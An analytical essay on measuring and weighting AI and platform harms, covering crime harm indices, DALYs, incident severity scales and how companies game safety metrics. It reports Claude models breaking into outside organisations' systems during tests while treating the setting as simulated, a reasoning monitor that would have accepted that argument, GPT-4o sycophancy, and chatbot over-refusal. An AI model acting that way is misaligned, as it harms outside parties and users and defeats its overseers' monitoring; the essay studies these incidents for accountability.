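| 100 | 11,000 | 5,000 | A |
| 300 | 13,000 | 13,000 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 41,000 | B |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | 401,000 | B |

The break-even weight also depends on exposure. If A had twice B's traffic, the two would have equal risk per conversation at a weight of about 114. For any weight between 114 and 300, A would do more harm in total, but B would have the higher risk per conversation.

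Weighting serious failures heavily makes a total less certain, because they are rare and their number varies a lot by chance. From one year to the next, chance alone would typically change A's count of 10,000 mild failures by about 100 and its count of 10 serious ones by about 3. At a weight of 1,000, 3 more or fewer serious failures change the total by 3,000.

### Days in prison as a measure of harm

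Criminologists have the same problem, since a plain crime count gives a murder no more weight than a stolen bicycle. Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud proposed a solution in *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (2016), which weights each crime by the number of days in prison that sentencing guidelines in England and Wales give as a starting point. The starting point is the sentence for a first-time offender, before a judge considers what makes the particular case better or worse. If it is a fine, the weight is the time it would take to earn that amount at the minimum wage.

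| Crime | Weight, in days | Recorded in 2002/03 | Recorded in 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 5,475 | 1,047 | 553 |
| Rape | 1,825 | 12,925 | 16,038 |
| Robbery | 365 | 110,271 | 74,688 |
| Burglary of a home | 20 | 437,583 | 245,312 |
| Theft from a vehicle | 2 | 663,679 | 300,377 |

The number of recorded crimes fell by 37% over this period, but the weighted total fell by only 21%. Police recorded 363,000 fewer thefts from vehicles, which reduced the weighted total by less than a million days. They also recorded about 3,100 more rapes, which added 5.7 million days.

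Weighting doesn't remove the bias caused by changes in how readily people report incidents, and can make it worse. The rise in recorded rapes may mean that more victims went to the police rather than that more people were raped. If recorded rapes had stayed at their 2002/03 level, the weighted total would have fallen by 25% instead of 21%.

Sherman and colleagues exclude crimes that police or store detectives discover on their own, such as drug possession, because those numbers rise when they look harder. By the same reasoning, a measure of child abuse would exclude what Amazon finds by scanning its training data. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)*, from the University of Cambridge, describes a later proposal to report police discoveries separately from crimes reported by the public. An AI laboratory could likewise separate the failures its own monitors find from those that users report.

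#### Objections to prison-based weights

Sherman and colleagues argue that the sentencing guidelines have democratic authority because Parliament delegated the task of writing them to the Sentencing Council. The weights are also free and stable from year to year. No comparable official list exists for AI failures, so a laboratory that sets its own weights can't claim the same authority.

But prison sentences reflect how much the offender is to blame as well as how much harm was done, as *The risk of negative feedback loops in some weighted measures of crime* (2024) points out. A chatbot can do great harm without anyone intending it, so a scale that includes blame could give such a failure too little weight.

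The Cambridge index also adds up repeated crimes against the same person as though they were unrelated, but repeated assaults by a partner over years may do more harm than the same number of assaults on different strangers. A fixed weight per chatbot reply would likewise miss the extra harm of confirming one user's delusion 50 times.

Another objection is that an equally reasonable method gives very different results. The UK's Office for National Statistics has its own Crime Severity Score, which uses the average sentence that courts actually impose. Ashby (2017), in *Comparing methods for measuring crime harm/severity*, applied both methods to the same crimes in England and Wales:

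| | Cambridge index | Crime Severity Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rape, share of all harm | 36.3% | 20.1% |
| Burglary of homes, share of all harm | 2.1% | 16.1% |
| Weight of an assault with injury | 19 days | 184 days |
| West Midlands Police area, rank by harm per resident | 3rd | 17th |

If a quarter of the central government grant to police depended on these scores, the choice of method would change annual funding by more than £1 million for 33 of the 43 forces. Ashby considers both methods better than an unweighted count but sees no reason to prefer one over the other.

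Weights based on actual court sentences can be biased, according to the 2024 paper, because courts in England and Wales give some minority ethnic offenders harsher sentences. This can raise the weight of crimes these offenders are often convicted of, such as drug offences. If police then send more officers to areas with high scores, they will make more arrests there and reinforce the pattern. The paper finds no evidence of this problem in the Cambridge index, because the index takes its weights from sentencing guidelines. AI severity weights based on court settlements could have a similar bias, since harm to victims who can't afford to sue would count for less.

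### Years of healthy life

Health researchers measure harm to the victim instead of punishment. Their unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is the loss of one year of healthy life:

> DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × its disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for a loss equivalent to death. To set the weights, researchers describe two people with different conditions to thousands of survey respondents and ask which one is healthier. The more the respondents agree, the further apart the weights of the two conditions are. Researchers use separate questions about the value of saving lives and preventing illness to fix the two ends of the scale. This turns the respondents' rankings into numbers that researchers can add.

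Suppose one chatbot failure leads to the death of a 20-year-old who would have lived another 60 years in good health, and another causes a week of distress with an assumed disability weight of 0.1. The death amounts to 60 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) and the week of distress to 0.1 × 7 ÷ 365, or about 0.0019, so the death is as bad as roughly 31,000 weeks of distress.

Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, who updated the weights for a worldwide study of disease, found that they can change with details in how a survey describes conditions. One weight rose from 0.369 in the 2010 version to 0.589 in the 2013 version, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Answers barely differed when the survey described a condition as temporary instead of chronic, which supports treating duration separately, as the formula does.

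Critics also consider DALYs unfair to disabled people when officials use them to choose between treatments, because an extra year of life for somebody whose condition has a weight of 0.589 counts as only 0.411 of a healthy year. A more practical limit for AI failures is that DALYs cover only health. They would include a sexual deepfake or a wrongful accusation of fraud only through its effect on the victim's health, and would leave out the humiliation or lost income.

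### Publishing and varying the weights

The ratio between the worst and the mildest harm varies greatly between scales. Sherman and colleagues describe a scale from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission that gives a murder 14 points and a minor misdemeanour 1. In a US survey of public opinion, the most serious crime scored about 360 times as much as the least serious. On the Cambridge index, a homicide counts 5,475 times as much as a common assault.

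If serious and mild AI failures were as far apart as the two ends of these scales, Laboratory A would rank worse under the Pennsylvania ratio, and Laboratory B would rank worse under the other two. An honest analyst could reach either conclusion, so a laboratory that publishes a weighted total should also publish the weights and the number of failures at each level, so that readers can apply their own weights.

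It should also recalculate the total over a wide range of weights and report where the ranking changes. People who disagree about whether a serious failure is as bad as 1,000 mild ones or 50,000 would still agree that B did more harm, because both figures are above 300. If reasonable people disagree about whether the weight should be above or below 300, we can't rank the two laboratories from the data.

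### Severity scales for AI incidents

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) divides actual harms into incidents, serious incidents and disasters, and potential harms into hazards and serious hazards. These categories are useful for deciding which events need an urgent response, but they have no numerical weights.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, rated some entries in the AI Incident Database on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "critical". According to the database, "moderate" includes injuries, while "severe" includes the death or grave injury of a small number of people. Each level above "negligible" also includes events that almost caused harm of that severity. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* presents a more general framework and leaves the severity and spread of harm to future versions.

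MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate entries in the AI Incident Database, has the most detailed scale. It has five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", for each of 13 types of harm, including physical, financial and psychological harm. Because the tracker rates one incident at a time, it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

Mylius (2025), who developed the tracker, says in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the same severity level in two categories doesn't represent the same amount of harm. An analyst therefore can't assume that a catastrophic financial loss is as bad as a catastrophic physical injury, or use the levels as weights and add them across categories.

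#### How often raters agree

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test in which two experts separately rated each of 10 incidents on 10 types of harm. Their agreement had a weighted kappa of 0.31, which researchers conventionally call "fair". In this version of kappa, a disagreement of three levels counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

Several language models matched or exceeded that score when MIT compared their ratings with those the experts agreed on after discussion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agreed rating contains fewer individual quirks than one expert's first opinion and so is easier to match. The comparison also covered only 10 incidents, so small differences between raters mean little.

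Better instructions can reduce disagreement among raters but not eliminate it. Paeth and colleagues found that raters using CSET's categories still differed after repeated revisions, partly because of their cultural and personal backgrounds. Intangible harms are especially difficult to rate because raters often can't tell whether any harm occurred.

Weighting can turn small differences in severity ratings into large errors. In 2025, Mylius estimated from spot checks that the tool's rating differed from a person's by one or two levels for about 20% of incidents. If each level had ten times the weight of the one below, the weights of those incidents would be 10 or 100 times too high or too low.

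### Rates by severity in Claude conversations

Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations is an example of a laboratory publishing rates by severity. Sharma and colleagues defined the levels as follows for the three kinds of distortion they looked for:

| | Distorted beliefs | Distorted value judgments | Distorted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Claude leaves a minor error uncorrected | User occasionally asks for its opinion on values | User asks for advice on minor decisions |
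| Moderate | Claude validates a questionable belief | User regularly asks it to judge right and wrong | User regularly hands over some important decisions |
| Severe | Claude confirms a delusion or fabricates information | User systematically hands over moral judgment | User hands over many decisions in different areas of life |
| Rate of severe potential | 0.076% | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.01% to 0.076% |
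| Conversations with moderate or severe potential | 7,200 | 7,883 | 13,172 |
| Rate of actual distortion | 0.048% | None found | 0.018% |

The bottom row counts conversations with signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting that they sent a message Claude had written. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had these rates and 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

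The largest problem depends on the severity weights. Distorted beliefs have the highest rate of severe cases, but distorted actions have almost twice as many moderate and severe cases together. Assume that the conversations in the table are all those of their kind in the sample. About 1,140 of the 7,200 belief conversations were then severe. If severe action cases were as rare as the published range allows, there were 150 of them, and the break-even weight is:

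> (13,022 − 6,060 moderate cases) ÷ (1,140 − 150 severe cases) ≈ 7

Distorted beliefs are therefore the larger problem only if one severe case counts for more than about 7 moderate ones. The threshold would be higher if severe action cases were more common. Anthropic could remove this uncertainty by publishing the exact number of conversations at each severity level.

Rates of actual harm provide some evidence for setting weights. On the same assumption, about 10% of conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs contained signs of actual distortion, compared with 2% for conversations with the same potential to distort actions. Belief cases might therefore deserve a higher weight than action cases. But the gap could also come from differences in detection, since belief in a conspiracy theory is more likely to show up in the conversation than later regret over a decision.

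The severity of a failure depends on the user as well as the reply. Signs of actual harm were more common among users who were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or inclined to treat it as an authority. Giving each kind of reply a single weight would hide this difference, so a laboratory might need to weight failures more heavily when they reach people in crisis.

### Four security incidents with almost no public exposure

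Exposure-weighted measures work best for failures that happen often enough to count. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The incidents involved no ordinary users, so a failure rate for public conversations would not include them.

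Anthropic nevertheless considers the incidents serious, and more severe than the behaviour described in its earlier safety documents. Its assessment changed as it learned more. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that they were not in a simulation and had acted recklessly. A severity weight set in July would probably have been too low. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate, so the rating may change again.

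The rate of these failures depends almost entirely on the denominator. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six test runs, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It later found the fourth in transcripts its first search had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

| What counts as a failure | Denominator | Rate |
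|---|---|---|
| Each of the first three incidents | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| Each run in those incidents | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Each of the four incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| A severely harmful action in a simulated version | Simulated runs of one model | About 80% |

The rate of 1 in 120 million is the least informative, because many of those transcripts gave the model no chance to enter an outside system. The 80% comes from tests in which Anthropic recreated the circumstances for the model whose behaviour worried it most. Two newer models behaved the same way about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply outside a simulation, but they suggest the circumstances were rare and the failure was likely once they arose. A low rate per run is therefore reassuring only if such configuration mistakes remain rare.

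The count of four also leaves out a related incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. In that incident, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

Severity weights would have to be large for these incidents to outweigh common failures. The four incidents involved seven runs in total. To equal the 76,000 severe conversations that Sharma and colleagues calculated for one day of a large chatbot's use, each run would have to be about 11,000 times as bad as one of those conversations, and no existing scale can show whether it was.

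### A failure that nobody has seen

A catastrophic failure may dominate the weighted total before it has ever happened. Suppose a laboratory checks a billion conversations and finds a million mild failures, 10,000 serious ones and no catastrophic ones. With a weight of 300 for a serious failure, the observed harm is:

> 1,000,000 + (10,000 × 300) = 4 million

By the rule of three, catastrophic failures could still occur at a rate of up to 3 per billion conversations. If one of them is as bad as 10 million mild failures, the harm that the laboratory has not observed could be as high as:

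> 3 × 10 million = 30 million

A failure that nobody has seen could therefore add more than seven times as much to the total as everything in the sample. But 30 million is an upper limit, and the true figure may be zero, so the laboratory can say only that the total is between 4 million and 34 million.

That range depends mostly on how many conversations the laboratory has checked. If a competitor's model behaved identically but the competitor had checked only 100 million conversations, its upper limit for catastrophic harm would be 300 million per billion conversations. A laboratory would need to check 7.5 billion conversations without finding a catastrophic failure to bring the limit down to the 4 million of observed harm. Future conditions would also have to resemble those in the sample.

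For such failures, tests of particular safeguards are more informative than a rate. Anthropic checked its safeguards against the first three incidents and found that the security filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three. A newer monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the most worrying one, because it would also have accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic can fix this weakness without knowing how often it matters.

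### Whether to report catastrophic failures singly

Evaluators can leave very rare failures out of the weighted total and publish a full account of each. Averaging hides these failures unless they are given an enormous weight, and then the total depends on a guess. As with the Cruise collision, a description of what happened is more useful than one extra failure in the figures. After the security incidents, Anthropic added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests. Its earlier tests had never combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution.

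Critics reply that alarming cases attract more attention than their importance warrants. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the disclosures reflected a real worry or were marketing, and notes that the break-ins would not have happened without prompting. Anthropic itself cautioned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. The models were running without the security safeguards used in its public products, and the company thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. If Anthropic moved most of its safety staff to such cases, it might neglect the far more common conversations that reinforce users' delusions.

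The critics are right that a dramatic story is a poor guide to how a company should divide its effort. But a weighted total that includes these incidents is no better, because a plausible change in their weight could move them from the bottom of the list of priorities to the top. It is more practical to publish each account with the facts readers need to judge its importance, such as how many similar opportunities passed without a failure, which safeguards were off, how much damage the failure caused and whether it could happen in public use. A laboratory can then use weighted rates to set priorities among common failures and judge the rare ones case by case.

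### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim place it third in a sequence that begins with a hazard, such as a chatbot that gets drug doses wrong. The hazard becomes a dangerous situation when a user asks about a dose. If the user reads the wrong answer but checks the packet, the result is a near miss, and if the user takes the wrong dose and falls ill, it is a harm event.

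CSET's scale puts an event in which a few people almost died at the same level as one in which they did die. This is reasonable for deciding what to investigate, because the two may have the same cause. It would greatly overstate the harm in a weighted total, while a weight of zero would ignore a warning. A compromise is to weight a near miss by its chance of having turned out badly:

> weight of a near miss = chance that it would have caused harm × weight of that harm

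If a harm has a weight of 1,000 and a near miss had a 5% chance of causing it, the near miss has a weight of 50. The chance is hard to estimate because each event happens only once. A rater who thought the chance was 50% would give the same near miss a weight of 500.

AI researchers have an advantage here because they can restart a model from the same point and see what it does. In one of the four security incidents, the model identified the system as real and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack, which suggests that the good outcome was partly luck. Reruns can't show how the outside organisation would have responded, so they estimate only the model's part of the risk.

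Analysts should also keep near misses separate from actual harms. Suppose 100 dangerous events each have a 5% chance of causing harm weighted at 1,000. On average, 5 of them cause harm, for a total of 5,000. The other 95 are near misses. Adding them at a weight of 50 each would raise the total to 9,750, almost double the harm that occurred.

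## How the choice of metric changes what laboratories do

A laboratory whose harm total includes near misses can lower the total by preventing near misses or by no longer recording them. Companies face a similar choice with every safety metric that regulators, customers or their own managers use to judge them. Most of the evidence on how they choose comes from social media platforms, which have been judged by such metrics for longer than AI laboratories have.

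### Rewarding what is easy to measure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is an example. OpenAI relied on users' approval, which is usually a fair sign that a reply is helpful but was misleading in this case because people often like flattery.

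Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, analyzed a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bigger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get better scores but less teaching of what the tests leave out.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 safety engineers, and each extra engineer on a problem helps less than the one before:

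> harm prevented = 10 × √(engineers on measured failures) + 10 × √(engineers on unmeasured failures)

Splitting staff evenly between the two kinds of harm prevents 71 units of each, or 141 in total. If outsiders judge the laboratory only by the measured failures and it moves all its staff to those, it prevents 100 units of measured harm and none of the other kind. Without any cheating, the published figure improves by 41% while the total harm prevented falls by 29%.

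Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed salary than to reward only the measurable part of a job. This assumes the worker will put some effort into every task without a bonus, which is reasonable for a teacher but less reasonable for a company, because a company without safety metrics still has revenue to pursue and measures it every day.

### TikTok's limit on its own safety tools

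In *Measuring Risk*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute report, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) found evidence of this conflict. They compared the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok publish under the EU's Digital Services Act with internal documents and expert reports from US lawsuits.

In its assessments, TikTok presents its screen-time tools as an important protection for teenagers. According to the lawsuits, its managers approved the tools on condition that they cut time on the app by no more than 5% for groups such as minors and heavy users. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent over four hours a day on TikTok, so 5% was about 12 minutes. One employee noted that these users also saw advertisements, and that revenue could fall if they spent less time on the app.

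TikTok may not have strictly enforced its limit on how much the tools could reduce use. In its own trial, the tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. The weekday cut alone is nearly 10% of the 104 minutes a day averaged by users whom TikTok believed to be under 15. Either the trial covered heavier users or TikTok accepted a larger drop than its rule allowed.

The lawsuits also revealed that few people used the optional tools. Between 77% and 91% of TikTok's users had the daily time reminder, which was on by default, but only about 1.5% had turned on screen-time breaks. Meta predicted that 1% of teenagers would use Instagram's optional break reminder, and 0.4% turned it on. If 1.5% of users adopt a tool and each cuts their use by a tenth, total use falls by 0.15%. A regulator who asks only which tools exist would give a company the same credit for an optional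 tool as for a default one.

Meta also allowed each change to its ranking algorithm to worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers and 0.1% for users in general. Chapman and Steinberg read this as a greater tolerance for harm to teenagers. It could also be a statistical precaution, because figures for a smaller group vary more by chance. The limits apply to each change separately, so ten changes in a row, each just within the limit, could make teenagers about 2.4% less safe.

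Plaintiffs selected most of these documents, and the companies had not yet had a full chance to answer them. Many of the figures are undated or predate current tools, and most cover only US users. They are good evidence of what the companies measured but weaker evidence of how safe the apps are now. The public assessments contained little of this information. Meta reported removing 6.8 million items from Facebook in one quarter under its rules on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, but that number could be high because enforcement was excellent or because the problem was huge.

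### Good and bad ways to improve a score

Each of the main metrics gives a company a reason to do something useful and a cheaper way to get the same improvement on paper:

| Metric | Useful behaviour it rewards | Cheap way to improve it | Evidence that companies do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident count | Preventing harms that people would report | Looking, recording and sharing less | Expert testimony, and records from other fields |
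| Prevalence | Catching failures before many people meet them | Narrower rules, a more lenient grader, more harmless traffic | Rules and labelling have changed, but no proof of intent |
| Time to mitigation | Quick repairs | Starting the clock late, or making a shallow fix | Quick decisions that left harmful posts online, but no proof of intent |
| Reach | Releasing to a few users first | Hiding how far a failure spread | Vague or missing view counts; deliberate hiding is only argued |
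| Severity-weighted total | Working on the worst harms | Rating failures as milder than they are | Only argued for AI |

### Counts penalise companies that look

Reports of child sexual exploitation show how a count can make a diligent company look bad. Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, found that Meta filed between 85% and 95% of all reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse, each year from 2019 to 2022. Meta's services are enormous, but it also searches them much harder than most companies do. Telegram, based in Dubai, had no duty to report to NCMEC. When NCMEC notified it of abuse material in 2021, Telegram took an average of 8 days to act, compared with 1.2 days for the industry. Ranking the two companies by reports filed would still have made Telegram look safer.

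Companies can also choose a unit that makes a problem look smaller. For 2021, Twitter disclosed 12,883 unique images and videos of child sexual exploitation, while NCMEC counted 86,666 reports from Twitter. Grimm suspects that Twitter wanted to play down the problem. Counting unique files is a sensible way to measure how much distinct material exists, but it leaves out how often people share it.

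A company that wants credit for enforcement has the opposite incentive. In 2021, Meta began counting sexualised comments about children and inappropriate contact with them in the same category as abuse images, and its total jumped. Grimm wonders whether Meta wanted to impress readers with the size of the number, but admits that this is speculation. Repeated copies also inflate the total. About 90% of what Meta reported in October and November 2020 was identical or visually similar to material it had already reported, and copies of six videos made up more than half.

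Policing provides the clearest evidence that an organisation under pressure records less. The police inspectorate for England and Wales estimated in *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014) that forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes that people reported to them. Inspectors blamed poor training and supervision as well as pressure to meet targets, so the 19% cannot all be attributed to gaming.

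#### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

Legal liability gives AI companies a stronger reason to avoid recording incidents than a bad score does. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) uses it to explain why companies have not contributed to shared databases as the founder of the AI Incident Database had hoped. Someone suing over a product has to prove harm, and a court can order the company to hand over its written records of harm. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, calls this the "duality of safety data and product liability", because the record that helps an engineer fix a failure also helps an injured user win in court.

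McGregor has spent eight years asking companies and governments for this information, so the account deserves weight, but nobody has measured how many incidents stay hidden because of liability. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some failure rates despite the legal risk. Publishing did have a drawback for OpenAI, whose figures on suicidal thinking led to an entry in the AI Incident Database.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This could make the product of a company that had a failure safer, but its competitors would not learn from it. For governments, McGregor recommends starting with security incidents, because companies are used to sharing information about software vulnerabilities and doing so threatens them less. Governments would then cover other incidents, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm,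 at a later stage.

#### Protected reporting in aviation

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, protects people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system on the FAA's behalf. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who wrote it unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years.

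NASA warns that the number of reports to its aviation safety reporting scheme cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. The scheme therefore gives up the count as a measure of safety to get better accounts of what went wrong. A regulator that ranked airlines by the number of reports would discourage people from filing them.

An AI version of the FAA's promise could protect an engineer who reports a dangerous failure, but it would not solve the problem McGregor describes. The FAA's promise protects individuals from the regulator, while AI companies mainly fear lawsuits from users. A law could keep safety reports out of court, but victims would lose evidence. The internal figures from TikTok and Instagram became public only because of lawsuits.

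One compromise is to protect the report but leave the original logs available to a court. A company would then gain no legal advantage from staying silent, and a victim could still find out what the chatbot had said. Since 2005, US law has shielded the safety reports that hospitals prepare for approved outside organisations from use in court, but it has not shielded patients' medical records in the same way.

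### Lowering prevalence without reducing harm

YouTube has tracked its violative view rate, the main measure of its responsibility work, since 2017. It compares a forbidden video that stays up for more than a day but gets 100 views with one that gets thousands of views within hours. A team judged by views has good reason to prioritise popular violations like the second, whereas a target for removal time would favour work on the first. YouTube said in 2021 that it was removing 75% of automatically detected violating videos before they had 10 views.

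The same target gives the team a reason to resist stricter rules, because the rate can rise as soon as YouTube bans something new. YouTube has tightened its rules anyway, for example on gambling in 2025. A target for the rate also does not limit the total number of views that forbidden videos receive. The NZ Herald reported that YouTube declined to disclose that number, arguing that a percentage put the problem in context. An AI laboratory could lower its rate by adding its chatbot to a shopping site, where millions of people would ask harmless questions. No laboratory is known to have done this for that purpose.

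#### Meta's narrower rules on hate speech

Meta narrowed its hate speech rules in January 2025. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) notes that the new version explicitly allows users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Views of such posts stopped counting towards the prevalence of hate speech. Meta presented the change as a defence of free speech, so any fall in its measured prevalence may have been a side effect. To measure this effect, Meta would have to label the same sample of posts under both versions of the rules.

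The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that also counted Grok's images, tested the effect of Meta's changes from outside. It collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the announcement, and judged both periods by Meta's current rules. This removes the effect of the narrower definitions. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* gives the results by category, and ASIS International gives the totals:

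| Comments breaking Meta's rules | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 |

These are counts, and a new presidency may have drawn more comments of every kind. The number of comments would have had to more than triple to explain the whole rise. The AI models that classified the comments also made mistakes, and Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* puts their accuracy at about 79%. That can't be the accuracy across all 8 million comments, because it would mean about 1.7 million errors, far more than the 102,000 comments the group counted as abusive. If it means that about a fifth of the flagged comments were harmless, such errors alone would not make the abusive count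 triple.

Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". Both sides could be right. Meta changed its rules in the first days of 2025, so a stable rate during the year is little evidence of whether it was higher than in 2024. An average across all of Facebook could also stay flat while abuse of 100 politicians rose sharply. An incident count is even less informative, since OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026) treats the whole episode as a single entry.

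#### More lenient graders

A company could also lower prevalence by telling its reviewers or its grading model to count borderline cases as acceptable. Meta's figures show that labelling can change the result substantially, but the changes Meta disclosed in 2025 raised prevalence, which a company gaming its score would avoid. In the second quarter, Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram entirely to better measurement. An AI laboratory may be more tempted to game its score because it often writes the rules, trains the model and chooses the grader, but evidence that any laboratory has done so is lacking.

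### The cost of removing or refusing too much

The easiest way to reach zero violations is to block everything. A platform that deletes every post and a chatbot that refuses every request both have a harm rate of zero, so a harm metric needs a second figure for the legitimate posts or requests that a company blocks.

Meta has begun to publish one. Meta estimated that in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day, one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. In January 2025 it set out to reduce them, and it now reports precision:

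> precision = correct removals ÷ all removals

Precision was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. By mid-2026, according to Meta, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

A company can raise precision by getting better at telling good posts from bad ones, or by removing only the most obvious violations. Suppose a platform has 1,000 violating posts and raises the level of certainty it requires before removing anything:

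| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Correct removals | 850 | 455 |
| Precision | 85% | 91% |
| Wrongful removals | 150 | 45 |
| Violating posts left up | 150 | 545 |

Precision rises and wrongful removals fall by 70%, but the platform leaves up more than three times as many violating posts.

Meta's improvement seems to have come partly from removing less content. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, argues that Meta made fewer mistakes because it was looking for fewer violations. A rough calculation supports this. By mid-2025, Meta had cut mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. If precision there rose from 85% to 91%, the share of removals that were wrong fell from 15% to 9%, which alone would have cut mistakes by 40%. Removals would have had to fall by about 58% to account for the rest. The calculation is rough because Meta's precision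 figures are global, while its 75% figure is for the United States. Meta acknowledged that its effort to reduce mistakes had increased the prevalence of violent content on Facebook.

The decision may still have been right, because each mistaken removal silences someone who broke no rule. Meta may have judged that far fewer mistaken removals justified a little more violent content. Readers can assess that judgment only because Meta publishes both prevalence and precision.

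The choice of denominator matters for mistakes too. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in a quarter. If people posted 200 billion items, Meta could have wrongly removed almost 200 million of them.

Complaints are a poor substitute for measuring precision. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* lists 95,300 items that Facebook restored in the last quarter of 2021 after acting on them under its rules on suicide and self-injury. Users appealed only about 200 decisions in that category. Some of the restored items may date from earlier quarters, but appeals could explain only a tiny share of the restorations.

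#### Over-refusal in chatbots

Over-refusal, the chatbot's version of a wrongful removal, happens when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe questions, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them. Newer models may do much better, but the result shows that a developer can make a model look safe while making it less useful.

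Because violations are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more good replies than bad ones. Suppose a service sends a billion replies, of which 10,000 are violations. A filter catches 90% of the violations and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless replies:

> wrongful refusals per violation prevented = 1,000,000 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 111

The filter cuts the violation rate by 90%, which would look impressive in a safety report. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the severity weights. Annoying 111 users may be acceptable if the violations are instructions for suicide, but probably not if they are mild insults.

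A refusal can do harm. A user in crisis who gets a curt refusal may not ask anyone else, and someone who can't get an answer about a drug dose may guess. Users may also move to a less careful chatbot, whose failures would then appear in another company's figures. These harms are plausible but hard to measure, because the laboratory rarely learns what the user did next. It can at least have people check a random sample of refusals, and then publish the share they found unjustified.

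### Late clocks, hidden spread and milder labels

A company judged on time to mitigation can improve its figure by acknowledging a problem later, if the clock starts then. It can also stop the clock with a shallow fix, such as blocking the exact words in a complaint while the same request in other words still works. The digiQ tests, in which TikTok assessed reports quickly but left most of the content online, fit this pattern, but they don't show that a speed target caused the bad decisions, since TikTok may interpret the law differently. An outsider can make it harder to pass off a shallow fix as a real one by continuing to sample for the failure after the company declares it over.

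A company judged by reach has a reason to release a model to a few users first, to avoid looking for copies, and to publish view counts in an uninformative form. Google and Pinterest report how many forbidden items they removed before 1, 10 and 100 views. Twitter's lowest cutoff was 100 views, so readers could not tell a post that nobody saw from one with 99 views. Grimm takes the wide bands as a sign of Twitter's poor moderation. Wide bands can also hide poor moderation, although nobody has shown that Twitter chose them for that purpose.

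A laboratory can lower a severity-weighted total more by relabelling one serious failure as mild than by preventing hundreds of mild ones. Reporting laws strengthen this incentive because a company must report an incident to the authorities only if it is serious enough. For AI, this concern remains theoretical, with no documented case. Anthropic did the reverse when it judged its models' break-ins more serious in September 2026 than it had in July. Raters who don't know how a label will affect the company would have less reason to bias it, and they could independently rate a sample of the same cases.

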